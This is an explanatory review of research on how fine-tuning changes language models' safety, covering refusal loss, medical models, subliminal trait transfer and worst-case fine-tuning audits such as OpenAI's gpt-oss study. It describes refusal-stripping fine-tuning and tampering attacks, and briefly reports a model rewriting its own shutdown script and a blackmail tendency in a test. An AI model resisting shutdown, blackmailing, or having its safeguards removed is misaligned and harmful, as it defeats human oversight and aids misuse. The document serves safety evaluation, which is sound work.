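A law firm that fine-tunes a model on its contracts to improve drafting probably has nothing harmful in its dataset. The training can still change how the model answers dangerous requests, as Qi and colleagues found in 2023 with standard instruction data. Researchers use the term "safety drift" for any change in measured safety, for better or worse, between an original model and its derivative.

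In *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026) examined 100 models. Some were medical and legal models already in wide use, and others were controlled adaptations of open models, which the researchers tested alongside the originals. Harmless fine-tuning caused large changes in measured safety, and models often improved on some safety tests while getting worse on others.

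Published models and controlled adaptations make up for each other's weaknesses. A published medical model may differ from the original for several reasons, since its maker may have added safety data or merged in another model. A controlled adaptation isolates the effect of fine-tuning but may not resemble the models that hospitals and law firms use.

Fine-tuning can make a model safer by one test and less safe by another, because each safety test is only a list of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. Suppose the law firm's model was fine-tuned on careful legal memos. It may now warn people more often that the law varies between states, which raises its score on a test of misleading advice. It may also have learned to answer every question in full, including one about hiding money from a creditor, which lowers its score on a test of refusals.

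### Fewer refusals, by very different amounts

On tests that count only refusals, the changes have mostly been in the same direction. In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) present SafeTune, a software library for measuring and repairing drift. To demonstrate it, they fine-tuned four small assistants on up to five kinds of harmless data, using LoRA and one pass through each dataset. They then averaged each model's refusal rate over seven tests of harmful requests. The table shows the change in each average, in percentage points.

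| Original model | Refusal rate before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Fifteen of the 16 fine-tuned models refused less than their originals. The topic of the training data partly predicts the damage, since maths data did little and general instructions did a lot in every model. But code data cut Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate from 78.1% to 13.6% and left Qwen3-4B's almost unchanged. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences may be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 64 points.

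The average also hides disagreement between tests. After medical training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 79.5% on HarmBench and 22.1% on AdvBench, both lists of harmful requests. Someone who ran only HarmBench would have seen little cause for concern. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues found that even trivial changes in how a test is set up can shift the results.

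Routine business data can have a similar effect. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, researchers trained open chat models with up to eight billion weights on 5,000 real pairs of messages from booking support. On average, the share of harmful requests that the models strongly refused fell from 42.6% to single digits. The damage was worst when the messages still contained customers' personal information, though it is not obvious why such details should affect refusals.

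General safety tests can miss the harm that matters most in a particular field. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, and its decision-quality score rose from 0.341 to 0.524. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But on prompts designed to provoke unfair lending, the share of answers that cited attributes such as sex or religion as reasons rose from 66.7% to 95.8%.

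The model's refusals of those lending prompts also fell, from 8.3% to zero. That may be a difference of only two refusals, because all the lending percentages are multiples of one twenty-fourth, which suggests a test of about two dozen prompts. The original model was already bad at this task, and fine-tuning seems to have made it worse.

### The same data in nine languages

Translating the training data tests how far its topic determines drift, because the language changes and the content stays the same. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 harmless prompts and answers with the help of a language model. They translated these from English into eight other languages, including Hindi, Irish and Portuguese, and fine-tuned six models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights on each version, repeating every run with three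 random seeds. In total they tested 357 models, including the original models and versions trained with different settings.

The safety test has 440 harmful requests on 44 topics. The score is the share of requests that the model complied with, so a higher score is worse. The table gives results for the smallest model in each family on requests in English.

| Model | Original | After training in English | After training in Portuguese | After training in Hindi |
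|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

Fine-tuning on the same thousand examples made Gemma more than twice as compliant with harmful requests, but made Qwen less compliant. The Qwen result is not clearly an improvement, because the model also complied less with harmless requests. A model that can't answer anything properly will pass a test of refusals, and Hawkins and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning damaged Qwen.

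The language of the test mattered too. Training the larger Gemma-3-4B in English hardly changed how it answered harmful English requests, and training it in other languages generally made it comply with fewer of them. But after training in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese requests as the original model had. A tester using only English could have reported that the model had become safer.

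Even the direction of drift can depend on the training settings. When Llama-3.2-1B was fine-tuned on the Hindi data, its compliance with harmful requests in Hindi rose from 23.0% to 25.3% under a gentler setting and fell to 13.7% under a stronger one. Changes in general ability did not reliably predict changes in harmful compliance either. The two tended to rise together in Gemma-3-1B, but in Llama-3.2-1B, compliance rose as ability fell.

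Some of these differences may come from translation errors. Native speakers judged 17% of a sample of the Irish translations inaccurate, compared with 2% or less in the other languages. Automated judges add some uncertainty too, and *Lost in Refusal* (2026) recommends that a native speaker read a sample of answers before anyone relies on a change measured by such a judge. Neither problem is likely to explain changes as large as Gemma's. Drift occurs in both directions, and its size is hard to predict from the topic of the training data.

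### Medical models

There are more of these comparisons in medicine than in most fields, and their results seem to conflict. In one, medical models were about as risky as general ones but in different ways. In another, a medical version was worse than its original on nearly everything. In a third, the result depended on the model.

*Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, 2026) compared three medical and three general models on 200 real patient questions. Three language models rated the answers for six kinds of risky wording, such as specific doses and overconfident claims. Every model's average risk was between 1.24 and 1.43 on a scale from 0 to 5. But two of the medical models, BioMistral and OpenBioLLM, gave fewer instructions involving high-alert drugs such as insulin and made more overconfident claims. The third, Med42, gave fewer doses without becoming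 more overconfident.

Doshi suggests that the difference comes from the training material. BioMistral and OpenBioLLM continued pretraining on biomedical text, which tends to sound confident, while Med42 was trained on clinical instructions. This explanation is plausible but far from established. OpenBioLLM and Med42 both descend from Llama 3, and Doshi compared them with Phi-3.5-mini and Llama 3.1, so some of the differences may not come from medical training. The judges also agreed least on the two categories behind the main finding, high-alert drugs (0.19) and overconfidence (0.31), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

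*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) compared Qwen3-8B with a medical version of the same model. The researchers gave both models clinical cases in a tidy form and then in a messier one. In some of the messier cases, the patient denied drinking although blood tests pointed to alcohol. When cases contained such contradictions, the original model abandoned 9 of the 33 judgements it had got right in the tidy version (27%), while the medical model abandoned 14 of 28 (50%). The medical model also gave biased judgements in 13 of 40 pairs of cases that differed only in details such as the patient's sex or age, compared with 6 of 40 for the original.

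Shen and colleagues conclude that the medical version was worse on every safety measure, but their results contain one exception. The medical version extracted slightly more information from emotional accounts, although both models did this very poorly. The numbers of cases are also small, and a gap as wide as the one between 9 of 33 and 14 of 28 would arise by chance about one time in ten. Shen and colleagues report a much stronger statistical result for contradictions, but it compares the medical version's tidy and messy cases, not the medical version with the original.

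In the third comparison, the models had to refuse harmful orders. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) had language models control a simulated hospital robot and gave them 270 such orders, including one to ignore an emergency alarm. It compared 14 medical models with their general counterparts and found no significant overall benefit from medical training. The UltraMedical models did better than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe did worse. The result for Google's MedGemma depended on its size.

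All three findings can be true because the researchers measured different behaviours, and training can change a model's tone without changing what it refuses, or the reverse. Doshi looked at the wording of answers to honest questions, Shen and colleagues at clinical judgement under confusing conditions, and Nakao and Takemoto at obedience to people who mean harm. OpenBioLLM, which appears in two of the comparisons, was about as risky as the general models when it answered patients, yet more willing than the model it was fine-tuned from to carry out harmful orders.

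Summary scores can also hide changes in safety. Doshi's overall score counts only the most severe risk in an answer. If training replaces a risky dose of severity 3 with a false reassurance of severity 3, the score stays the same although the patient faces a different danger. In Nakao and Takemoto's comparison, improvements in some models partly cancel deterioration in others, so an average change near zero doesn't mean that medical training had no effect.

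Finally, "medical fine-tuning" covers many training recipes. One recipe can have a fairly consistent effect, as in *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations. The medical version of Qwen3-8B scored 4.50 for safety, while the original scored 5.60. For the versions with 32 billion weights, the scores were 4.85 and 6.40, so the larger model lost more. A hospital choosing between medical models learns little from knowing that each had medical training.

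### Forgetting

The simplest explanation for a loss of refusals is that the model forgets them, since supervised fine-tuning does nothing to preserve behaviour outside its dataset.

Refusals may be especially easy to lose because they came from fine-tuning. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* describes how training on a narrow dataset often produces changes that further training easily reverses. The researchers fine-tuned a language model with different proportions of new data mixed into its pretraining data, then resumed ordinary pretraining and measured how the model forgot what it had learned. The more concentrated the new data, the more this forgetting depended on curvature, which is how the slope of the training loss changes as the weights move. The model had only 70 million weights, so the result is suggestive at best for a modern assistant.

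If forgetting causes the loss of safety, including refusals in the training data should help. *Lost in Refusal* recommends that fine-tuners try adding copies of a few dozen of the original model's refusals. They should then check whether the model has started to refuse harmless requests.

But safety behaviour that seems forgotten may still be in the model. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that fine-tuned models keep much the same pattern of losses on harmful content as their originals, regardless of the fine-tuning method. The researchers infer that safety behaviour has moved to less influential parts of the network rather than disappeared. Their repair method uses this shared structure to make harmful answers less likely without returning the model to its original state. Forgetting alone also doesn't easily explain why some models refuse more after training.

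### Compliance without confusion

A model might comply with a harmful request because it no longer detects the harm, or because it detects the harm and answers anyway. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026, *DataShield*) tried to distinguish these possibilities in Llama3-8B-Instruct by finding two directions in its activations.

For the compliance direction, they paired each of N harmful requests *x*<sub>i</sub> with one answer that complies, *a*<sub>i</sub>, and one that refuses, *r*<sub>i</sub>. They then took the average difference between the activations:

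$$v_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl[\,h_l(x_i, a_i) - h_l(x_i, r_i)\,\bigr]$$

Here *h*<sub>l</sub> is the average activation at layer *l* over the words of the answer. A harmfulness direction came from a similar comparison between harmless and harmful requests, using activations at the last token of the request, before the model starts to answer. In the middle layers, the two directions were almost at right angles, so the model's representation of whether a request was harmful was largely separate from its tendency to comply.

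Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on harmless instructions, then gave the original and fine-tuned versions a new set of harmful requests. Fine-tuning moved the activations very slightly towards the harmless side of the harmfulness direction, but much further along the compliance direction. Harmful and harmless requests still formed clearly separate groups. The researchers conclude that the fine-tuned model could still tell the two apart and had become more compliant in general.

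This fits the earlier finding, in *Any-Depth Alignment*, that a model's activations can contain information about harm that the model does not use to refuse. It also helps explain the customer-support result. Nearly all of the thousands of booking messages show staff doing what the customer asks, so training on them could strengthen the model's habit of complying without teaching it anything about dangerous requests.

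However, even if researchers can separate two groups of activations, the model's later layers may no longer use the difference. And finding a rise along the compliance direction is almost the same as finding that the model complies more. Using the direction to choose training data before training begins provides stronger evidence.

### How unrelated training reaches refusals

Neither forgetting nor compliance explains why training on an unrelated subject, such as tax law, should change the weights behind refusals when a network has billions of others it could use. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that training can leave those sensitive weights alone at first and still begin to change them later.

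They treat the model's *n* weights as a point in a space with *n* dimensions, which fine-tuning moves by Δθ. They then consider one safety skill, such as refusing dangerous requests, and assume that the original model performs it perfectly. Any change in that skill is then a loss. The loss is zero at the starting point and cannot go below zero, so it has no slope there, and for small moves it grows with the square of the distance:

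$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\, \Delta\theta$$

The matrix F is the Fisher information for this skill. It measures how strongly the model's output responds to small changes in single weights and in combinations of weights.

F is close to zero in most directions, so the model can move almost freely along them, but in a few directions F is large and a small move does a lot of damage. Springer and colleagues cite a study in which removing a carefully chosen 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety behaviour.

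The usual reason for expecting harmless fine-tuning to be safe is that a random change to the weights would almost always move them very little in the directions that affect safety. In a model with *n* weights, on average a fraction *d*/*n* of the squared distance moved falls within any *d* chosen directions. With 1,000 safety-sensitive directions and eight billion weights, that is one part in eight million.

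However, training follows the slope of the fine-tuning loss, and the slope changes as the weights move. Let *g* be the slope at the start and H the matrix that describes how it changes from place to place. If training moves steadily downhill for a time *t*, the weights have moved by approximately

$$\Delta\theta(t) \approx -t\,g + \tfrac{1}{2}t^2 H g$$

Now let P pick out the part of a movement that lies in the sensitive directions. If training starts out completely clear of them, P*g* is zero and the first term contributes nothing. The second term still contributes ½*t*²PH*g*. Springer and colleagues assume that PH*g* is not zero and write γ for its size, so the sensitive part of the movement grows as ½γ*t*². If the loss curves by at least λ in these directions, then putting this distance into the first formula gives

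$$\Delta u \gtrsim \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma t^2\right)^2 = \tfrac{1}{8}\lambda\gamma^2 t^4$$

Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the damage by 16.

In an invented example, a model has one weight, *x*, that matters for the new task and another, *y*, that matters for safety. Both start at zero, the fine-tuning loss is −*x* + 0.1*xy*, and the safety loss is 50*y*². At first, training changes only *x*, so a test of the first step finds nothing wrong. Once *x* has grown, lowering *y* also reduces the fine-tuning loss, so training starts to lower *y* too. Between time 1 and time 2, *y* falls from about −0.05 to about −0.2, and the safety loss rises from about 0.125 to about 2.

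The mathematics shows what follows if three conditions hold: a few directions are sensitive, training doesn't move along them at first, and the curvature links the task to them. It doesn't show that a particular dataset meets these conditions. Springer and colleagues use maths problems as a leading example of harmless data that breaks safeguards, but fine-tuning on maths lowered safety by at most 5.6 points in the four models that Seth and colleagues tested. The link γ may be weak for some combinations of model and data, and knowing the data's topic isn't enough to determine its value. Seth and colleagues also note that researchers dispute whether safety occupies a small, separate set of directions.

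The result applies only to small movements early in training. Damage can't keep growing with the fourth power of time, and Hawkins and colleagues saw the sharpest safety changes after one pass through the data, not after three. The loss Δ*u* also measures any departure from the original model's behaviour, including more frequent refusals. The argument therefore explains why behaviour can change during fine-tuning, but it can't predict the direction of the change.

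A defence that checks the first update would miss the problem in the two-weight example. Blocking every change to *y* would prevent it, but in a real network the sensitive directions can change during training, so a fixed block may stop covering them. This doesn't make protection impossible. In Seth and colleagues' demonstration, the best method for constraining training gave higher refusal rates than the original models had in all four cases shown, although several other methods did little better than no defence. A very high refusal rate can also mean that a model refuses harmless requests.

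In a June 2026 follow-up, Turbal, Metevier and colleagues generalize the geometric argument into a framework meant to give guarantees about when fine-tuning will damage safety.

### Predicting drift from the data

A warning would be more useful to fine-tuners before training. Zhang and colleagues score each training example by how far it shifts the model along the compliance direction. On three models and two harmless datasets, training on high-scoring examples substantially weakened safety, while training on low-scoring ones preserved it. Open-ended questions with long answers tended to do the most damage. Because the researchers chose the examples before training, these results support their explanation better than the activation measurements alone.

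The size of the internal change is less helpful. Hawkins and colleagues tracked how far fine-tuning moved the boundary between harmful and harmless prompts in each model's activations. In five of the six models, training in English moved it furthest, yet those versions often behaved most like their originals. In both Llama models, the smallest shifts came with the largest increases in compliance with harmful requests, while in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, small shifts came with more refusals.

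Filtering data can also fail for reasons that its designers do not understand. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini trained only by supervised fine-tuning. Its unwanted traits included confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail in one highly contrived test, both of which came largely from the teacher model that wrote its training answers. For small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed both traits, but deleting the same prompts did not. Apparently, the new answers taught the model to behave differently, while the examples that remained after deletion could still pass the traits on. Engels and Nanda do not know which examples, or which features of them, were responsible.

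## What can an audit of the original model show about its derivatives?

Fine-tuners can't yet reliably predict from their data how training will change a model's safety, so many of them will rely on whatever testing the original model has already had. Using an audit of the original to make a claim about its derivatives means generalizing from one measured set of weights to every set that someone could make from it.

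### One set of weights and all the sets within reach

Let θ be the original weights and *h*(θ) their score on some test of harm, from 0 to 1. Let B be a budget of data, computing power and skill, and R(B) the collection of all weight changes that this budget can produce. The worst derivative within the budget scores

$$H(B) = \max_{\Delta\theta \in R(B)} h(\theta + \Delta\theta)$$

Leaving the weights unchanged requires no fine-tuning, so Δθ = 0 is always in R(B) and H(B) is at least *h*(θ). A bad audit result therefore sets a lower bound on the worst case, since anyone can use an exact copy of the original, but a good result gives no useful upper bound on H(B).

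Suppose two models both score 0 on a test of dangerous chemistry. One has learned the chemistry but is password-locked, and training it on a single example raises its score to 0.8. The other never learned any chemistry, and training it on the same example leaves its score at 0. Because the audit results are identical, an auditor couldn't use them to tell which model has the dangerous derivative. Any upper limit on a derivative's score that held for every original model scoring 0 would have to be so high that it ruled out almost nothing.

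If we also assume that the score can rise by at most L for each unit of distance the weights move, and that the budget allows a distance of at most *r*, then H(B) cannot exceed *h*(θ) + L*r*. But nobody knows L for a real model, and it is clearly large in some directions. Qi and colleagues removed most of Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals with six weight updates, and a limit that allowed for that would be too high to be reassuring.

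Whether the maximum is the right quantity depends on who is using the audit. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights has to consider the worst derivative, because only one person needs to make it. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. A hospital cares only about its own derivative, which may be far from the worst.

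Toh and Jain treat these two questions as one when they argue that evaluations do not transfer. Their evidence shows that H(B) is high for refusal tests, even on a small budget, but it does not show how most derivatives behave.

### Refusals, knowledge and gaps

Of an audit's findings, those about refusals are the least likely to hold for derivatives. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) estimated how harmful modification could make 21 open-weight models with up to about eight billion weights. They scored harm from 0 to 1 by how fully, specifically and convincingly a model answered harmful requests. For each model, they looked for the modified version that scored highest on harm while losing at most 10% of the original's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. All 21 models could be made to exceed 0.74, including five whose makers had added defences against such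 changes.

The limit on lost capability excludes modified models that agreed to every request but had become too incompetent to help much. The measurement is strong evidence that a determined fine-tuner can remove refusals from models of this size, but like any harm rate, it doesn't show how dangerous the resulting models are.

Tone and other propensities are not much more durable. Doshi's medical models differed from general ones in how confidently they wrote, and Domingues and colleagues changed how often models deceived people by training the models on unrelated bad advice. More dramatic findings may not carry over to derivatives either. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, in 40% of the relevant tests without added guardrails, DeepSeek's flagship model altered the script meant to switch it off. That rate describes one set of weights in scripted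 situations, and a derivative's rate could be much higher or close to zero.

Broad knowledge and skill carry over better. In Domingues and colleagues' experiments, capability usually changed little while some kinds of bad behaviour became far more common. If an original model can explain organic chemistry, most of its derivatives probably can too. But careless training can damage a small model, as it seems to have done to Qwen3-0.6B in Hawkins and colleagues' study.

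Fine-tuning can fill a gap in a model's knowledge, and how long that takes depends on how the gap arose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that filtering dangerous text out of the pretraining data, as in *Deep Ignorance*, leaves a more lasting gap than making a finished model forget dangerous knowledge. The best methods for making a model forget withstood only several hundred steps of fine-tuning when other researchers attacked them. An auditor who only asks the original model questions can't tell how the gap arose, because the model fails to answer in both cases.

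### Flaws that run in families

Fine-tuning can easily undo the good results found in an audit of the original model, but defects often survive because fine-tuning is unlikely to correct a bias or weakness that its dataset doesn't cover. Tse and colleagues list embedded biases and vulnerability to hostile inputs among the flaws that can spread from one original model to a large share of the applications built on it, causing many to fail in the same way. A company that hosts its own model can fix such a flaw for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but each downstream developer has to choose to adopt it.

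Derivatives can also pick up traits from one another. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained more than a list of numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the same original on the rest. The fresh copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, compared with 12% before the training. A model trained on insecure code passed some of its misalignment to a new copy in the same way. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models came from different originals.

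A shared origin matters because the same weight change then has the same effect in both models. Suppose the teacher's weights are θ + Δ<sub>T</sub>, where Δ<sub>T</sub> is small, and the student starts at θ. Let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs on the training inputs respond to small changes in θ. If the student learns to match the teacher's outputs by reducing the squared error, its first step is

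$$\Delta_S = \eta J^{\top} J\, \Delta_T$$

where η is the learning rate. To see whether this step goes towards the teacher, multiply the two changes together entry by entry and add up the results:

$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta\, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The result can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. It moves towards the teacher whenever the teacher's change affects the outputs on those inputs at all, even if they are only lists of numbers. A student from a different original has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general result. Their proof covers a single small step, so the evidence that the effect survives full training comes from their experiments.

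Neither an audit of the original nor a reading of the training data would reveal this problem. A fine-tuner could start from an original that passed every test, train it on harmless-looking text written by one of its other derivatives, and end up with that derivative's unwanted traits. Researchers planted the traits in these experiments, so it is unclear how often this happens by accident. But the risk gives fine-tuners a reason to record which model wrote their data, as well as what the data contains. Some flaws may also appear only after someone changes a model's weights.

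### Making the worst derivative first

Before releasing a model, an evaluator can use worst-case fine-tuning to try to create a dangerous derivative that nobody has made yet. The best-known example is OpenAI's study of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticize developers for usually judging the risks of open weights by how often the released version refuses requests. They set out to measure how capable a determined attacker could make the model.

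OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They simulated this attacker using OpenAI's most effective reinforcement learning methods. They first trained the original model to stop refusing requests. It then refused almost none of the unsafe prompts, and its score on a hard science test held up. They then trained it further in biology, with access to a web browser, and separately in cybersecurity, using capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

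The comparison models were OpenAI's closed model o3 and several open-weight models. The biology tests used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
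| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Lower | Not compared |
| Simulated computer networks, without hints | Both solved none | Not compared |

An ordinary audit can make a model's refusal look like a lack of ability. On the long-answer questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused, while human experts scored about 20%. After fine-tuning, the model scored higher than the experts.

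In cybersecurity, an audit of the original model would have given an almost accurate picture of the derivative. The original never refused the cybersecurity tasks, and fine-tuning raised its score on the professional challenges by less than the margin of error. None of the other methods that Wallace and colleagues tried added more than four percentage points. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on promising approaches, and its developers had already trained it extensively in such skills. In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and using the browser. The original's score was therefore a better guide to the derivative where it measured a capability than where it measured a propensity.

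OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the study's tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI also asked how much the release would add to what was already available, and found that another open-weight model scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues say these findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

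They also warn that, under the second argument, if each new open-weight model is only slightly more capable than the last, every release can look harmless by comparison even as the series moves towards a dangerous level of capability.

### How hard did the evaluators try?

An evaluator can try only some of the possible changes. If the attempts are Δ₁ to Δ<sub>k</sub>, the worst result they find obeys

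$$\max_{j \le k}\, h(\theta + \Delta_j) \;\le\; H(B)$$

as long as each attempt was within the budget. OpenAI's stated aim, which Infosecurity Magazine quoted, was to estimate a "rough 'upper bound'" on the harm that adversaries could do. Mathematically, the best attempt so far gives a lower bound. It works as an upper bound only if the evaluator is better at this than any real attacker will be, which is a judgement about people and resources that the test scores can't confirm. A high score settles the matter, because the dangerous derivative then exists. A low score is worth only as much as the effort behind it.

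OpenAI asked several outside groups to examine that effort. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methods and made 17 recommendations. According to the model card, OpenAI adopted nine of them, while METR's table lists eight. Some of the changes were substantial, including correcting a biology test that had overestimated performance and adding training data for the skill in which OpenAI's models were furthest behind human experts.

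OpenAI considered only those METR suggestions that it could carry out in 14 business days with data it could get. An attacker has no such deadline because the weights stay public, and training methods improve in the meantime. The budget B therefore grows over time, and H(B) can only grow with it. METR's review also left out better-funded groups, such as its example of a biology company that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and then publishes the result, which others could develop further.

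METR's most serious complaint was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for "High" capability. When METR raised this again, OpenAI replied that it had preregistered internal thresholds for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. This weakens the comparison with o3, which OpenAI had placed below "High" although it beat expert baselines on three of four biology tests. Outsiders can check that fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but they have to trust OpenAI that o3 was below the "High" threshold. METR had also signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed METR's account before publication. METR says it made one material edit as a result and did not change its conclusions.

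Wallace and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Their training data was fairly small, their tools were basic, and they did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. They had one indirect sign that restoring them might not help much. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, whose data had not been cut this way. But half of the data may have been enough to learn from, so this result is weak evidence about documents that OpenAI removed completely, the kind of gap that mattered in *Deep Ignorance*.

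Whether the tests were realistic also depends on the attacker. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional hacking challenge to reach a 75% success rate. Someone breaking into a live system would probably be caught long before that, but someone searching public code for flaws on their own computer could make that many attempts.

Some of the study's weaknesses made gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was. The study did not fine-tune the other open-weight models, so it probably underestimated what they could do and exaggerated how much gpt-oss would add. It also used OpenAI's training methods, which few attackers could match. The study gives good reason to think that gpt-oss was not much more dangerous than the open models available in August 2025. It gives weaker support for the claim that no derivative could be seriously dangerous, because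 that depends on an unpublished threshold and on what people do with the weights for years afterwards.

### Practice in 2026

By late 2026, this kind of testing had become an accepted recommendation, but there was still no agreed way to do it well. Tse and colleagues call it "a necessary step" before an open-weight release and say that developers should judge a model by what a well-resourced fine-tuner could extract from it. The *Singapore Consensus* also describes malicious fine-tuning as essential to assessing the worst case, but says it is unclear how to estimate that case rigorously.

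Thinking Machines published the weights of Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model, in July 2026. According to *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the tests behind that decision included a fine-tuning study of worst-case capabilities, internal evaluations and testing by four outside organisations. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes versions with suppressed refusals, which the company used to estimate what the model could do without safeguards. The company concluded that Inkling added no material risk beyond what other open-weight models already posed. The card gives no scores for these versions, so readers can't judge how hard the company tried to bring out the model's capabilities, as they partly can with gpt-oss.

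DeepSeek announced a risk policy on 3 December 2026. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that before the company publishes any model, it will test it without the guardrails used in its online service. This is a sensible change, but the model's trained refusals remain in place when the guardrails are removed, so the test still measures the original model and not its worst derivative.

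The same limit applies to the outside audit of DeepSeek's V4 Pro model. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) but had no power to revise or veto the findings. Faisal describes the testing as black-box, meaning the testers sent prompts and read the answers without access to the weights. The assessment also came out in late November, more than three months after the model's release, when anyone could already have fine-tuned it.

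Z.AI, which wrote the framework with Concordia AI, released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Vetted security partners first evaluated it under controlled conditions. Z.AI then widened access, and released the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. A staged release leaves time for worst-case fine-tuning while the developer can still decide not to release the weights, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will do it.

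### Modifying a model to learn about prompts

Changing a model's weights can be useful in an audit even if nobody outside the company will ever get them. An audit that relies on prompts has a version of the maximum problem too, because users will try prompts that the testers didn't.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) took models that had been through various treatments meant to remove harmful capabilities, and tried to restore those capabilities with 11 methods. Five methods changed only the input, and six changed the model's weights or activations. The success of these six helped predict the success of other input attacks that the researchers had held back, which usually did no better than the six. Fine-tuning could undo the best of the treatments within 16 steps.

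An auditor could therefore use a small amount of fine-tuning as a stress test. If none of the auditor's prompts elicit a capability but a few training steps restore it, the model still has it, and a future prompt may well elicit it. If fine-tuning doesn't restore it, the auditor has better evidence that the model lacks the capability. Che and colleagues observed this relationship in a limited set of models and attacks, though, and a new kind of prompt could be an exception.

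### What an original model has to offer

There is still a good case for auditing original models, because fine-tuning mostly works with what is already in the weights. A careful inventory of the original's capabilities therefore shows what people could redirect. It is also the only kind of testing that can be done once and reused across derivatives. Hugging Face alone hosts hundreds of thousands of them, too many for anyone to spend a million dollars on adversarial testing of each one.

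The gpt-oss results support this view, but only for audits that measure capability. An audit of the original's hacking skills would have closely predicted the fine-tuned model's performance, whereas an audit of its answers about biological threats would have missed nearly everything because of the model's refusals. An auditor who first suppresses refusals, gives the model suitable tools, allows it many attempts and tries training it on a few good examples will find most of what a low-budget fine-tuner could bring out. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models. If so, audits that leave refusals in place will become more misleading as models grow.

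The inventory is less reliable for abilities the original model has only parts of. An auditor who listed what the original could do would have missed the problems that the model in *ProRL* learned to solve and the ability that fine-tuning partly restored to Evo 2. But long training runs and specialist data cost more than an afternoon of fine-tuning on ten examples, so an audit can still indicate how expensive a dangerous derivative would be to make. That estimate is more useful for most release decisions than a verdict that the model is safe.

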